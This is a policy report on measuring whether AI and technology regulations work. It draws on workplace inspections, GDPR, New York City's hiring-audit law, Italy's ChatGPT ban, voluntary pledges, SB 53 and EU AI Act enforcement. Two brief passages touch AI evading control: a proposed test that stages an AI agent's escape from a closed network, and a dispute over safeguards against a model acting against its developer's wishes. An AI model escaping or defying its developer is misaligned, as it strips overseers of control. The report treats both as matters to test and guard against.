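In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who is subject to a measure. The two groups are then alike on average, so chance and the measure are the only likely explanations for a later difference. A government can't learn much by randomly assigning a law to six frontier developers, because groups that small would differ too much by chance. But it could randomly choose which of several hundred banks or hospitals to inspect.

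### Random safety inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others in the same industries and regions. When several workplaces matched, they chose the one closest in number of employees.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers also looked for unwanted effects. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found no significant effect on jobs, pay or sales, but the estimate for sales ranged from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%, so the study could have missed a fairly large loss.

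Levine described the study as a randomised trial, but the Department of Labor disagreed in its review. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery but not selected, so they had to find their own comparison group. The department therefore classed the study as a well-conducted difference-in-differences design and rated its causal evidence as moderate. Injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections, which supports the result.

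The same researchers later studied a federal programme that had properly recorded its lottery. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces. Serious injuries fell by 3% at those chosen for inspection, over the inspection year and the next three. About 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection was about 4%. The result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

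This estimate is probably too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that were not selected in the lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates the effect at 9% over five years. These studies are good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but the estimated size of the effect depends on the method.

Levine's testimony also explains why volunteers make a poor comparison group. A US programme for employers with good safety practices admitted only workplaces with below-average injury rates, so its members would have had fewer injuries than other firms even if the programme had done nothing. Companies that sign a voluntary AI accord may likewise have been more careful than others before they signed.

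### When a reporting law makes things look worse

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents a year, and companies report 10% of them. A government then makes reporting compulsory. The next year there are 800 incidents, but companies report half of them, so the number of reported incidents rises from 100 to 400.

| | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
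| After the law | 800 | 50% | 400 |

Reports have quadrupled, from 100 to 400, while harm has fallen by a fifth. Difference-in-differences would not correct for the extra reporting, because reporting changed only where the law applied. If reports in a country without the law stayed at 100, the method would give an estimate of 300 extra incidents caused by the law. The Commission's proposed indicator for the AI Act has the same weakness, and dividing the reports by the number of AI systems would not remove it.

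Better record-keeping can also make workplace injuries seem to rise. In the late 1980s, the US federal safety agency fined a few large factories millions of dollars for keeping poor records. According to Levine, very large factories then reported injury rates more than twice as high as before. He and his colleagues avoided this problem in California by counting workers' compensation claims, because inspections gave firms no new reason to record those differently.

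An evaluator of AI rules could also look for records that the law does not affect, such as the refunds that banks pay to fraud victims. Or they could inspect a random sample of companies' logs to estimate what share of incidents companies report. Dividing the number of reports by that share estimates the true total, here 400 ÷ 0.5 = 800. But a small error in the share can change the conclusion. If companies were reporting only 40% of incidents, the total would be 1,000 and the law would have prevented nothing.

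### The EU's data protection law and mobile apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. Using an economic model, they estimated that the shortage of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by 32%.

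The study had no good comparison group. The law applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is based, so apps that the law didn't cover were hard to find.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that did not meet new technical requirements, its first removal on such a scale. The number of apps in the Play Store fell by 116,654 in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and there was no similar drop in its store.

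This is a strong objection to blaming the law for all the apps that disappeared. It is a weaker objection to the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues report that their number fell by about half in Apple's store too. Something else may still have affected both stores. The number of new apps was already falling before May 2018, perhaps because developers had known about the law for two years or because the market was slowing. If developers were reacting to the law early, an evaluator who used those last months as the baseline could underestimate its effect.

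A survey of 650 German app developers provides some direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

The study also illustrates the difference between enforcement, behaviour and harm. By April 2022, European authorities had issued 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion. Apps became less intrusive after the law took effect, although this partly continued an earlier trend. But the researchers didn't estimate the value of the privacy that people gained, so their results concern the law's costs and can't show whether it did more good than harm.

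### Rules against rare catastrophes

Outcomes provide very little evidence of whether rules against rare disasters work. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a rule might halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82% if the rule does nothing and 90% if it works. Someone who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 53% if the ten years pass without a catastrophe, and lower it to only about 34% if at least one occurs.

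Evaluators can instead measure the steps that lead to harm. A regulator could send banks harmless forged invoices before and after a rule takes effect and count how many the banks' AI agents pay. It could also have testers stage an AI agent's escape from a closed network and time how long the developer takes to notice. These tests produce results within weeks and don't depend on companies to report their own failures.

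Companies may prepare for the tests they expect, so evaluators need to vary the tests and keep some secret. Near misses are also useful evidence, but a reporting law would distort their count just as it distorts the count of incidents.

Evaluators still need a risk model to connect these results to a catastrophe. In the earlier hospital example, a rule that halved the chance of backups failing once containment had failed would also halve the risk to patients, if attackers did not adapt and the model included every serious path to harm. Evaluators can test the backups directly, but they have to argue for those two assumptions.

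## What have the first AI rules and pledges changed?

The first AI rules and pledges have led companies to publish more about their systems, but there is little evidence that they have made the systems safer or fairer. The most detailed studies concern a New York City law on hiring software, and even these can't show whether employers discriminate less than before.

### New York City's law on hiring software

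Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a bias audit less than a year old for some of the automated tools they use to choose whom to hire or promote. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the duties in Local Law 144. Employers must also publish information about the audit and give candidates certain notices. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't stop employers from using a tool that does badly in its audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

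*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers visibly complied. In late 2023, 155 trained students looked for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These figures don't mean that 5% of employers complied. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a tool, so they don't know how many of the 391 needed to publish anything. Each row below fits what the students found:

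| Employers that needed an audit | Audit reports found | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 100% |
| 90 | 18 | 20% |
| 360 | 18 | 5% |

Even the count of 18 is uncertain. One employer published an audit but insisted that the law did not cover its tool, and the students missed some documents that employers later supplied. Employers may also send the notices by email or post, and the students would not have seen those because they did not apply for any jobs.

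The study contains one direct sign of changed behaviour. An employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York to comply. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair its human recruiters are, and no one is required to audit them.

### What the published audits show

The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8.

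Selective publication could explain much of this. A low ratio might help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer could decide that breaking the publication rule is the smaller risk. In interviews for a companion study, several auditing firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This result is closer than it looks to the earlier finding that 2.3% of ratios were low, because each report contains many ratios. The 386 ratios in the earlier finding came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about half of reports that long would contain at least one low ratio.

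Missing data is a more serious problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 in the worst case, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

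Some audits also reveal little about the employer that posts them. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of that employer's applicants. At least one auditor used scores from a random number generator.

Neither study measured harm. To do so, a researcher would need hiring rates by race and sex from before and after the law, in New York and in a comparable city, including rates from employers that publish nothing.

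### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. In that time the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's general information line with complaints of their own. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in 75% of the calls, the complaint never reached DCWP. If real complaints were lost at the same rate, people would have made about eight. That is still very few for a city with millions of workers, but rejected applicants can rarely tell that a tool was involved,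 let alone whether the law covers it.

DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The potential violations included doubts about the auditors' independence, the data and where companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI, sells these audits, so it could gain from stricter enforcement.

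The difference between one and 17 is strong evidence that DCWP's checks were poor, but much weaker evidence of how well employers complied. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so neither review covered companies that had published nothing. The count also doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the violations were only potential and one company could account for several.

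DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and look more closely at audits. But it declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody reports. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would be unlikely to find such evidence if it mostly waits for complaints.

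In June 2025, DCWP still described its approach to the law as "education-first". It now has a tougher commissioner, Samuel Levine, and a budget for a record 561 staff. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given to the City Council in May, lists settlements with delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and employment agencies but does not mention the hiring law. In the autumn, Levine set out a plan to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools because it expects more investigations.

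The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect its own employees, including how it hires them. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a report within three months of the study's completion but sets no deadline for the study.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected to how OpenAI had used such data in training and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for opting out of having personal data used to train models. The authority had made such changes a condition of lifting the order, so this is unusually clear evidence that enforcement changed a company's behaviour.

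The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment. They compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. In a 2023 paper, they reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

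A 50% fall seems too large for the loss of a four-month-old chatbot, and two days is a very short period. In a later version of their research, Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily records from more than 36,000 users and found instead that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban therefore seems to have had mixed effects on programmers, and the 50% figure is a poor measure of them. Because many people got around the block, neither version shows what work would be like without ChatGPT.

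Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices and reported that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had returns about 9% lower than those of less exposed companies during the ban. This suggests that investors expected the ban to be costly, but one month of share prices in a small market is limited evidence of actual losses. Like the study of mobile apps under the GDPR, this study measured costs but not the value of the privacy people gained.

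### Did companies keep their voluntary promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company's public record against a detailed checklist. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

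The checklist measures what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero if it kept the details secret, which it might have good reason to do. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge had any effect, because the company may already have been doing the same things.

The effect of a second pledge is easier to estimate. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. By the spring of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can explain at most nine, and some of those nine might have followed their competitors anyway. Even so, the public deadline seems to have made frameworks more common.

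Timing was a weak point in safety reporting. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety information about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, but the public could already use the model. A checklist that records only whether a company published a report would give Google full credit, even though the report came too late for people who had already started using the model.

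### Why transparency scores rose and fell

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models.

| Year | Companies | Average score | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' searches of public documents |
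| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | About 40 | A mix of both, with revised questions |

The rise in 2024 was partly real, since companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 questions each when the researchers asked them for reports. The index probably caused some of this improvement, because companies knew their scores would be public.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. If nine companies had stayed at 58 and four newcomers had scored 20, the average would have dropped to 46 without any company becoming more secretive. The researchers do think transparency got worse, but the averages alone can't show by how much. The spread between companies is more informative. IBM scored 95 in 2025 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so much more disclosure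 is clearly possible.

### California's SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 turned safety frameworks from a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Most of the largest developers already had one when the law took effect in January 2026, so the existence of a framework is little evidence that the law worked. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, more than two years after its first safety policy.

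The law's main addition is that a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The first public dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no sign that the model could.

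This dispute depends on a sentence that OpenAI wrote. Like Illinois's audit rule, SB 53 is easier on developers that promise less, so it could lead developers to write worse frameworks. Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and the watchdog's accusation does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%. Researchers could grade the 2027 frameworks on the same criteria and compare the scores, but a rise would not necessarily be due to SB 53, because Europe's rules for the same companies took effect at about the same time.

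### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Many large developers signed the code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signature is a promise to comply, and a company that has not signed may still meet its duties in another way.

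The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

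The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, almost one for each member of the evaluation unit. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish trade site TIC's en la Web, describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had not published training-data summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office.

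On 11 September, a European Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

Requests for information and threats of recall are evidence of enforcement, but they don't show that a company broke a rule or that any model became safer. Companies' answers could eventually reveal a good deal about compliance if the Commission publishes enough of them. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that the Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers.

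National governments have been slower. They will supervise most high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and had until August 2025 to set up a single point of contact for this work. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one.

Some duties are much easier to check. Since August 2026, providers have had to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. An evaluator could generate a few hundred images with each popular tool and count how many carry a mark. This would measure compliance without relying on the companies' own reports, but it would not show whether the marks prevent deception, because a fraudster can use a tool that doesn't add them.

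### What the EU's delay does to evaluation

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the Act's first two reviews are still due in August 2028 and August 2029. The reviewers will therefore have far less evidence than legislators originally planned:

| | Standalone systems, such as hiring software | Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
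| Original start | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| New start | December 2027 | August 2028 |
| Time in force before the review of supervision | 8 months instead of 24 | None instead of 12 months |
| Time in force before the review of the whole Act | 20 months instead of 36 | 12 months instead of 24 |

Twenty months may be long enough to count inspections and check whether companies have the right documents, but it is probably too short to detect a change in harm, especially if authorities spend the first year hiring staff.

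The delay also gives governments more than a year to collect the baseline that the Commission lacked in 2021. For example, they could send matched fictitious job applications through automated hiring systems now and repeat the test in 2029. But some companies had already prepared for the original date, so this baseline would miss part of the Act's effect.

The uneven start might also help evaluators, who could compare countries that set up their authorities early with those that were late. But countries with governments organised enough to start early may also have had less discrimination to begin with, and a company that sells the same software across Europe will probably not change it one country at a time.

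### Investment, start-ups and release dates

Delayed releases are the easiest drawback of regulation to observe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in about 180 countries in May 2023, but European Union users waited until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a model that could process images, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both delays arose mainly from data protection law, and the AI Act's duties for such models had not yet begun, so the delays are weak evidence about the Act's effects.

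The Bard delay probably cost users little, since they already had ChatGPT, and Google used the two months to add privacy controls.

The effect of rules on investment is harder to study. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the US before and after the GDPR took effect, and found that EU deals fell relative to US deals. This is reasonable evidence that a broad technology law can discourage investors, at least at first.

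The same comparison would work badly for the AI Act. US and European investment were already on different paths before most of the Act applied, because a few American developers had raised enormous sums. Any later gap would partly reflect that funding boom, as well as differences in energy prices and access to capital.

A comparison within Europe would be more convincing. Start-ups that sell hiring software face the high-risk rules, while similar firms that sell meeting-scheduling software mostly do not. If investors were avoiding hiring start-ups because of the Act, the postponement to December 2027 should have increased those start-ups' funding relative to that of the scheduling firms. Commercial databases already record such deals, so researchers could run this test soon. The equivalent test for discrimination would need data on rejected applicants, which employers seldom release.
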